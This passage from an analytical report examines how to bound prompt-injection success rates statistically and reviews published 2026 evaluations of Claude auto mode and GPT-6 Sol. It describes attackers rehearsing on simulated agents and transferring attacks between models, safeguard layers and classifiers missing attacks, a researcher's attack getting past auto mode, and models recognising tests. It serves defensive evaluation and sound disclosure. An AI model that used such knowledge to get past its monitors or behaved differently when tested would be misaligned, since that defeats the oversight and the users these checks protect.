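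A real attacker who tries hundreds of injections on a live agent also risks detection. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability θ, and each failed attempt has a probability d of alerting the operator, who then blocks the attacker. The attacker succeeds before that happens with probability

θ / (θ + (1 − θ)d)

If θ is 0.1% and d is 1%, the attacker has a 9% chance of succeeding before detection. Raising d to 10% lowers that chance to 1%. But with d at 10%, an attacker who arrives with an attack that works 80% of the time still has a 98% chance of succeeding before detection (own calculations). Detection therefore protects well against blind repetition but poorly against people who practised elsewhere.

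Practising on a similar system can be enough for an attacker to succeed against the real target. GPT-Red was given a description of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, and a close simulation of it. After practising on the simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals on the live agent, including changing the price of an expensive item to $0.50. This was a single system, and few attackers will have such an accurate copy. But many agents run on models that anyone can query, so an attacker can at least practise on the underlying model.

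Attackers do worse without access to the target model or one similar to it. Attacks that had broken GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 worked on Opus 4.5 only 1% to 5% of the time. An operator who denies attackers access to the model and its safeguards gains some protection, though how much depends on what similar systems they can use instead.

### What a failed search shows

If a strong adaptive attacker searches hard and finds nothing, that is evidence about other attackers of similar strength. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the risk remaining after a security test as the probability that an attacker with similar or fewer resources finds something the assessor missed.

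For a claim like this, the sample consists of searches instead of attempts. A single search with a million queries, each building on the last, is one observation of what such a search achieves. If several independent searches of the same system all fail, the zero-failure bound on the chance that another one succeeds is as follows (own calculations):

| Independent searches without a success | Upper bound for the next search |
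|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

The same calculation applies to people. Most models in the public competition had about 130 to 160 attackers each. If 150 people attacked a model and none broke it, the upper bound on the share of similar people who could break it with similar effort would be 2%. But if the true share were 2%, there would be an 87% chance that at least one of another 100 such people would succeed (own calculations).

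Even separate searches may not be independent. Wallace and colleagues found that attackers trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Ten runs of such an attacker might therefore all miss the same weakness. Training against many defenders made the attacks more varied.

Different kinds of attackers also miss different attacks. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the automated search of Nasr and colleagues succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded every time. With GPT-Red and GPT-5.1, the automated attacker did far better than the humans. A claim about attackers in general should therefore be based on tests with both human and automated attackers, and should state their budget, access and experience.

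### Effort to first success

Success rates approach 100% under a sufficiently strong attack, so they stop being useful for comparing defences. A red team can instead compare defences by the effort needed for the first success, measured in queries to the target, words generated by the attacker, working hours or money.

Wallace and colleagues measured how the number of successful injections against a coding agent grew with the total amount of text the attacker had generated. They used ten data-theft scenarios and ran each attacker three times. GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easy scenarios. GPT-5.5 then stalled, while GPT-Red kept breaking harder ones.

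Suppose a red team allows 1,000 queries in each of ten scenarios and breaks six, after 20, 45, 90, 200, 450 and 800 queries. The six successes took about 270 queries on average, but that average leaves out the four hardest scenarios. The median over all ten is between 450 and 800 queries, however many the other four would have taken. Dividing all the queries, including the 4,000 made in the unbroken scenarios, by the six successes gives about 930 queries per success (own calculations). The median is the safer summary, because queries per success is hard to interpret when the attacker improves during the search.

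The effort an attack takes also depends on the method. One well-known gradient method sends 512 queries in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all (own calculation), to optimise a short piece of text. A person with a good idea might need only ten queries. A measured effort is therefore an upper limit on the least effort an attack needs, and it can fall suddenly when someone publishes a better method. Cryptographers have the same problem with their best known attacks, but those attacks require far more computation than anyone can perform. Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing that situation with a defence that fails after a day of computation on a cluster of graphics processors.

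### The chance that the next attempt is something new

A red team can also use the Good-Turing estimate, introduced earlier for weaknesses, to gauge how often its search still finds new techniques. The estimate is the number of techniques seen exactly once divided by the number of attempts.

Suppose each attempt uses technique i with probability qᵢ. In n attempts, this technique appears exactly once with probability nqᵢ(1 − qᵢ)^(n−1). Adding this up over all techniques gives the expected number seen once, and dividing by n leaves

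Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)^(n−1)

Each term is the probability that the nth attempt uses technique i and none of the n − 1 earlier attempts did. The sum is therefore the probability that the nth attempt uses a new technique.

Software testers use this estimate in fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find errors. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) treats fuzzing like a survey of species, where the species can be paths through the program. A fuzzer can observe new paths even if it never finds an error, so testers can use the estimate to quantify the risk that remains after a campaign that found no vulnerabilities, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* explains. The reasoning is that an input that triggers an undiscovered error also does something new, so the chance of a new error can't exceed the chance of a new observation.

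Good-Turing often gives a weaker limit than 3/n on the success probability of the next attempt. After 720 failed attempts in which six techniques appeared exactly once, it gives 0.8%, compared with the zero-failure bound of 0.42% (own calculation). Its advantage is that it shows whether the search is still producing new techniques. An adaptive attacker needs only one technique that works, so a red team that keeps finding new techniques has good reason to continue.

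An agent has no direct equivalent of a path through a program, so the red team must decide what counts as a technique. The estimate is close to 100% if every wording counts as a new technique, because nearly every attempt is then unique, and close to zero if the categories are very broad. Dziemian and colleagues reduced more than 150,000 descriptions of attacks to nearly 1,000 clusters and then to 27 strategies. The three most successful strategies each appeared thousands of times. With categories that broad, a completely new idea would probably be put in an existing one.

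The estimate also depends on the sampling unit. The competition's organisers identified five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios. Each group contains at least six attacks, so counting by attempt gives a Good-Turing estimate of zero. But in four of the five groups, a single participant wrote all the attacks. Counting by participant gives 4/464, or about one new group for every 116 further participants (own calculations). The estimate by participant is more informative, because people who find a working attack tend to reuse it. It probably still understates the rate of discovery, because it excludes techniques that worked in only one or two scenarios.

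One attempt can also combine several techniques, which makes the estimate too high. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) describe a program whose 100th run enters a new region and covers over a thousand new parts of the code. The usual formula gives 10.21, which can't be a probability. Their method instead counts runs that contain at least one part seen only once, and gives 3/100. In tests on eight real programs, its median error was a fifth of the usual formula's. Attacks in the competition used four strategies on average, so a red team should count attempts in the same way.

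### How adaptive search biases the estimate

The derivation assumes the probabilities qᵢ stay the same throughout the test, but they change when the attacker learns. Suppose a working attack needs three separate refinements, and each has a 1% chance of appearing in a given query. An attacker who starts afresh each time needs all three at once, which takes a million queries on average. Keeping each refinement and building on it reduces the average to about 300 (own calculations).

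Many fuzzers work like the second attacker. A greybox fuzzer saves any input that reaches new code and modifies it to create more inputs, so the chance of finding a particular error rises during the test. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call this adaptive bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*. They found that estimators designed for a fixed distribution substantially underestimate the risk in such tests. An engineer who stops testing when the estimate reaches an acceptable level may stop orders of magnitude too early.

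The bias arises because old attempts dilute recent discoveries. Suppose a red team makes 10,000 attempts with a few familiar techniques and then finds a new approach. The next 100 attempts reveal five techniques, each seen once. The ordinary estimate is 5/10,100, or 0.05%. Using only the attempts since the discovery gives 5/100, or 5%, about a hundred times higher (own calculations).

Lee and Böhme describe two kinds of correction that Böhme and colleagues proposed. The first counts as new only what appeared once since a recent discovery, as in this example, but it still sometimes underestimates the risk. The second, which performed better, makes a separate estimate for each saved input from the variants created from it, then weights each estimate by how often the fuzzer chooses that input. A red team with an automated attacker could do the same for each draft the attacker revises, if it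 records which draft each attempt came from. But language-model attackers can change their approach more abruptly than a fuzzer can, so these corrections need testing before anyone relies on them for agents.

The test is simple but doubles the running time. Lee and Böhme ran their fuzzers for 48 hours and compared the estimates from the first 24 with how often they reached new code afterwards. A red team can likewise continue some of its searches to twice their planned length and count the new techniques that appear.

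## What do the published prompt-injection figures support?

In 2026, developers published several prompt-injection success rates at or near zero. The best of these results support an upper bound of a few tenths of a percent of attempts, or a few percent of scenarios, and only for attacks like those tested. In some cases, less prominent figures reported alongside a zero are better evidence than the zero.

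### The browser test of Claude Opus 5

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 in Claude Cowork, one of its agent products, on 129 browser environments with injections by professional red-teamers. It kept the environments out of the model's training and selected them so that the agent always saw the injection. A program in each environment checked whether the attack had succeeded. With auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, all ten attempts in every environment failed.

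The zero-failure bound is 0.23% per attempt if all 1,290 attempts are independent, and 2.3% for the share of scenarios that ten attempts would break (own calculations). The 2.3% figure is also a safe upper limit on the success rate per attempt, because the share of attempts that succeed can't exceed the share of scenarios with at least one success.

The results without safeguards suggest how strongly the attempts are correlated. In that test, about 48 of the 1,290 attempts (3.70%) succeeded, all in 11 scenarios. The design effect is between about 4 and 8.5, depending on how the successes were divided among those scenarios, so the attempts provide as much information as 150 to 310 independent ones. If attempts with auto mode are equally correlated, the upper bound on the success probability per attempt is between 1% and 2% (own calculations).

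For an operator whose agents encounter 10 million injections a year, a bound of 1% allows up to 100,000 compromises, although the same data are compatible with none. The bounds also depend on the 129 scenarios being a random sample of some larger population. Anthropic calls them "curated", so it is unclear what that population would be.

The zero doesn't show that Opus 5 is safer than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, with the same safeguards. Opus 4.8 with auto mode had one successful attack in 1,290 attempts, and if the two models were equally safe, a single success would be equally likely to occur with either. The zero also doesn't apply to Cowork customers who leave auto mode off. They still get one of auto mode's two safeguards, but Anthropic published browser results only for both safeguards or neither.

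### Do the two safeguards fail independently?

Auto mode combines prompt injection probes, which inspect incoming content for injected instructions, with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Anthropic writes that they act at different points "so that the two layers fail independently". An attack has to get past both layers, but that alone doesn't make the layers' misses statistically independent.

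Zero successful attacks can't establish whether the two safeguard layers fail independently. The safeguards matter only when an attack fools the model, and without them, attacks fooled Opus 5 in only 11 scenarios. If each layer misses 5% of such attacks and the layers fail independently, both miss 0.25% of them, and the chance of seeing no successful attack in the 11 scenarios is 97%. If the layers always fail together, both miss 5%, and the chance is still 57% (own calculations, with one attack per scenario).

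The older models in the same table provide more evidence because more attacks succeeded against them without safeguards. Those attacks succeeded in 81 of the 129 scenarios for Opus 4.8 and in 71 for Claude Mythos 5. Over all seven combinations of model and reasoning setting, about 1,150 attempts succeeded without safeguards and 2 with auto mode (own calculation). This is good reason to believe that auto mode stops nearly all attacks of this kind, though it isn't seven times as much evidence as one combination would provide, because all seven were tested on the same scenarios.

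The safeguards let through about 0.17% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, but this doesn't establish that their layers fail independently. Two independent layers that each miss 4% would let through almost the same share (0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16%). So would a single layer that misses 0.17%, combined with a second that catches nothing the first missed. To tell these apart, Anthropic would have to run the same attacks against each layer alone and against both together.

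### The coding test

For coding, Anthropic did report results with the probes alone. The attacker was Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan, which made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. The results for models in reasoning mode were as follows (last column is own calculation):

| Model | Without safeguards | With probes | Share of successes remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56%, 13 of 40 scenarios | 0.18%, 4 of 40 | 32% |
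| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03%, 23 of 40 | 2.09%, 15 of 40 | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31%, 7 of 40 | 0.09%, 5 of 40 | 29% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45%, 8 of 40 | 0.41%, 11 of 40 | 91% |

If the probes failed independently of the model, the share of successful attacks remaining after adding them would be about the same in every row. It is close to 30% for three models, but for Mythos 5 the probes hardly lowered the success rate, and attacks succeeded in more scenarios with them than without. Some of this may be chance, since there were only about 35 successes in a handful of scenarios. The attacks that work on Mythos 5 may also tend to be the ones the probes miss. Either way, multiplying a new model's attack success rate by the probes' miss rate on an old model is not a reliable way to estimate the new model's security.

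The table also shows that the browser test could have found no successes because it made so few attempts per scenario. With probes, about 14 of 8,000 coding attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, in four scenarios, a tenth of the total. If Anthropic had made only ten attempts per scenario, as in the browser test, instead of 200, there would have been about a 48% chance of no successes at all (own calculation). For similar scenarios, the upper bound on the share in which at least one of 200 attempts would succeed is 21% (own calculation).

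Anthropic let Shade practise on the same 40 scenarios it was later tested on, but only against earlier models, and then transferred the finished attacker to the new ones. Real attackers usually don't have this combination of advantage and disadvantage. In the public competition, attacks that had broken a weaker model failed every time on Claude Opus 4.5, so a low success rate for transferred attacks may reflect poor transfer as much as the model's robustness.

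This matters most for the comparison with Opus 4.8. Without reasoning mode, attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 38 of 40 scenarios and against Opus 5 in 8. If Opus 4.8 was among the models Shade was trained against, part of the difference would come from that training. Training a new attacker against each model, with the same budget, would rule this out.

Smaller differences in the table are also weak evidence that one model is more robust than another. About 45 attacks succeeded against Opus 5 and about 25 against Sonnet 5, a difference of 20. The standard error of that difference is at least 13 after allowing for clustering, if the two results are independent (own calculation). Anthropic calls Opus 5 "somewhat less robust" than Sonnet 5 here, but adds that the rates all lie in a narrow band.

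### Zero of 720 for auto mode

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) includes an evaluation of Anthropic's coding agent, which the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs. Trajectory Labs tested 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, with ten attempts in each. A successful attempt would have had a serious outcome, such as data theft, financial fraud or phishing for passwords. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode, and Claude Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 had the same result.

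The bound for each model is 0.42% if all 720 attempts are independent and 4.1% if only the scenarios are independent (own calculations). As in the coding test, the attacks were developed against an earlier model, here Claude Opus 4.7.

Trajectory Labs also ran the three models without auto mode or any other safeguards. On average, 0.09% of attacks succeeded, which is consistent with 2 successes in 2,160 attempts. The models therefore resisted almost every attack without auto mode, which left it little to prevent. If auto mode made no difference, there would still be a one in four chance that both successes fell in the unprotected half of the test (own calculations). The browser test is much better evidence that auto mode works, because 11 scenarios broke without it and none with it.

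Other tests in the same post suggest that auto mode's classifier misses a fair number of dangerous actions when it has to stop them on its own. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it. The 7% includes attacks that Apollo had already shared with Anthropic, so the rate for new attacks alone may be higher. But when Apollo retested on attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new classifier caught about half of those the old one had missed.

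In another study, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and had to approve the agent's commands. For each tester, the vendor replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of these commands. Testers who had already handled 50 or more requests rejected only about 5%. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. If human confirmation stops only 13.6% of harmful actions, it relaxes a target of 10^-8 per encounter to about 1.2 × 10^-8, compared with 10^-6 if it stopped 99% (own calculation).

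The evaluation gives fairly good evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's coding agent Codex with automatic review on, was more vulnerable than the Claude models. Of 720 attacks on it, 42 (5.83%) succeeded. Those successes must have occurred in at least five scenarios, while the Claude models had none in any scenario. Even if the successes occurred in only five scenarios, a difference as large and in the same direction would arise by chance only about 3% of the time (own calculations). With full access and no review, 19.03% of attacks on Codex succeeded.

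This comparison may not show how the finished products rank. Trajectory Labs connected both agents to the browser with its own software, which left out the safeguards built into each company's browser extension. The models also ran at different reasoning settings, and Anthropic notes that OpenAI had released a new version of its automatic review the week before the post.

### An attack outside the sample

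According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported on August 26 that an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode had worked in three of five runs in two set-ups and four of five in a third.

Both results can be true. The bound applies to the average over Trajectory Labs' attacks, and Rehberger's attack was not among them. Even an attack that works 60% of the time could make up 0.7% of the attack distribution without pushing the average above 0.42% (own calculation).

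The attack may not count as prompt injection. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) first described it that way, but Willison corrected this three days later, after a reader pointed out that the model never follows an instruction from the attacker. A test of indirect prompt injection could therefore exclude such attacks by definition, even though they can compromise a user's computer.

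Five runs are a very small sample, but enough to show that this attack's success rate is far above the average. The exact 95% interval for three successes in five runs is 15% to 95%, and its lower limit is about 35 times the evaluation's upper bound of 0.42%. If all three set-ups have the same success rate, combining them gives 10 successes in 15 runs and an interval of 38% to 88% (own calculations).

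Willison gives the rate as 80%, the highest of the three results. Picking the best of three small samples tends to overstate the true rate. The intervals also assume that Rehberger had settled on the attack before he started counting. If he tried many versions and reported the ones that did well, the true rates may be lower. Crosley notes that Rehberger warned that these were small samples and not a general success rate.

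Anthropic closed Rehberger's report as "Informative" instead of treating it as a vulnerability. According to Crosley, Anthropic's position was that auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, and that the real protection comes from isolating the agent from the rest of the computer and restricting its network access. Some earlier claims were much stronger. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's post, quotes an Anthropic employee who said in July that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Willison wanted more independent confirmation before believing it.

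The post's statement that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" fits the evaluation best of the three. Zero successes in 720 attempts can't support "every attack", however the attempts are correlated. The evaluation still has some value despite Anthropic's reply to Rehberger, because a safeguard can fail against a skilled researcher and still stop most of the attacks that a typical user will meet.

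The version of Claude Code that Trajectory Labs tested, 2.1.205, is also no longer current. By September 1, Anthropic had released 2.1.257, which approves fewer actions automatically. This change probably made auto mode safer, but the bound for 2.1.205 doesn't apply to the newer version.

### OpenAI's scores for GPT-6 Sol

OpenAI reports defence rates instead of attack success rates. It published OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the system card for two new models, on October 7. The scores reached a wider audience through press reports such as 鲍, in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, an article on the Chinese business news site Wallstreetcn:

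| Test | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction hierarchy | 99.99% | 99.79% |
| Indirect prompt injection | 97.13% | 95.80% |

The first test covers direct injections, and the second covers instructions hidden in outside content. Attacks on GPT-6 Sol succeeded 2.87% of the time in the second test, nearly 300 times the rate in the first.

The article gives no sample sizes, and without them a score can't be turned into a bound. If the 99.99% is a simple share of attempts and at least one attack succeeded, there must have been at least about 6,700 attempts, because one success in fewer attempts would give a score that rounds to 99.98% or less. The upper bound on the attack success probability would be 0.07% for one success in 6,700 attempts and 0.017% for ten in 100,000.

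The 97.13% score could come from a far smaller test. Five successful attacks in 174 attempts would give this score, with a 95% interval for the attack success rate of 0.9% to 6.6%. So would 287 successes in 10,000 attempts, with an interval of 2.6% to 3.2% (own calculations). If the attempts are clustered in scenarios, both intervals are too narrow.

A drop from GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.05% for direct injections to 0.01% would be a fivefold improvement if both figures came from the same test. OpenAI would need about 15,000 independent attempts on each model for that difference to be twice its standard error (own calculation).

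The new scores again come from attacks by GPT-Red, which OpenAI has also used in training. The two tests use different attacks, so part of the 2.86-point difference between the scores may come from how hard those attacks are. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) treats that difference as the gap through which real attacks get in. The same model, Claude Opus 5 without safeguards, would score 99.4% in Anthropic's coding test and 96.3% in its browser test. Because scores depend on the test, nobody can rank GPT-6 Sol against Opus 5 from these figures.

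OpenAI also reports, from a different set of tests in the same card, that more capable models increasingly recognise that they are being tested and sometimes mistake an obstacle that belongs to the test for a prompt injection. If a model is more suspicious during tests than in ordinary use, the measured attack success rate will be too low, and a larger sample won't correct that.

### What developers disclose

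The four results differ in how much a reader can check:

| | Opus 5, browser | Opus 5, coding | Auto mode in Claude Code | GPT-6 Sol, as reported in the press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,290 | 8,000 | 720 | not given |
| Scenarios | 129 | 40 | 72 | not given |
| Source of attacks | professional red-teamers | Shade, trained on earlier models | optimised on Opus 4.7 | GPT-Red |
| Scenario-level rate | given | given | follows from the zero | not given |
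| Grader | program | not given | not given | not given |
| Confidence bound | none | none | none | none |

Anthropic's tables are the most useful of these because anyone can calculate the bounds from them, though Anthropic doesn't report the bounds itself. The same card gives margins of error for a test of 120 conversations about elections, such as 91% ± 4%, but none for prompt injection. The usual formula for such margins would have given ± 0% for the browser test, which is worse than giving no margin.

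The card also lacked results from a bug bounty, in which outside participants attack Anthropic's latest model directly. Anthropic had reported such results before, but it was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 when the card appeared. The results would have usefully complemented those from attacks transferred from earlier models.

For jailbreaks, OpenAI compared GPT-6 Sol and Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol at several attack budgets, and 鲍 reports that the new models did better at all of them. Such a comparison is more informative than a single score because it shows how quickly a defence weakens as the attack budget grows. The same presentation would suit prompt injection.

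All these figures go out of date quickly. Anthropic released Opus 5.5, with a new set of injection results, two months after Opus 5, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came six weeks after the GPT-6 Sol card. A company that cites an older figure for the model it uses today may be citing a test of a different system.

### A checklist for a defensible claim

A developer who publishes a low attack success rate should state:

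1. **System version.** The model, its reasoning setting, the product and its version number, the safeguards that were on, and the date.
2. **Attack source.** Who or what produced the attacks, which systems they practised on, and whether the developer had seen the attacks or scenarios before.
3. **Attacker's access and budget.** Whether the attacker could query the system under test and see its responses, and how many queries, hours or dollars went into preparing the attacks.
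4. **Scenarios and attempts.** How many scenarios there were, how the tester chose them, how many attempts each received, and how many of both succeeded. The developer should also say whether anyone fixed these numbers in advance.
5. **Grader audit.** How the grader decides, how many known successes it caught, and who read a sample of the attempts it marked as failures.
6. **Bound at both levels.** The upper confidence limit per attempt and per scenario, even when the count is zero, with the kind of attack to which it applies.

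Only the audit requires new experiments, and most of this fits in a table note. None of the six items requires a developer to reveal how an attack works.

The published sentence about auto mode was that none of the 720 attempts succeeded. For Opus 5, a version that follows the checklist would be:

In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs in July 2026, Claude Opus 5 at high effort in Claude Code 2.1.205 with auto mode withstood all 720 attempts, ten in each of 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. The attacks were optimised on Claude Opus 4.7 with an undisclosed budget and were not adapted to the tested system. For attacks and scenarios of this kind, the 95% upper bound on the success probability per attempt is 0.42% if all attempts are independent, and the 95% upper bound on the share of scenarios that ten attempts would break is 4.1%. Both bounds assume that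 the grader missed no successful attack, and Anthropic has published no audit of the grader.
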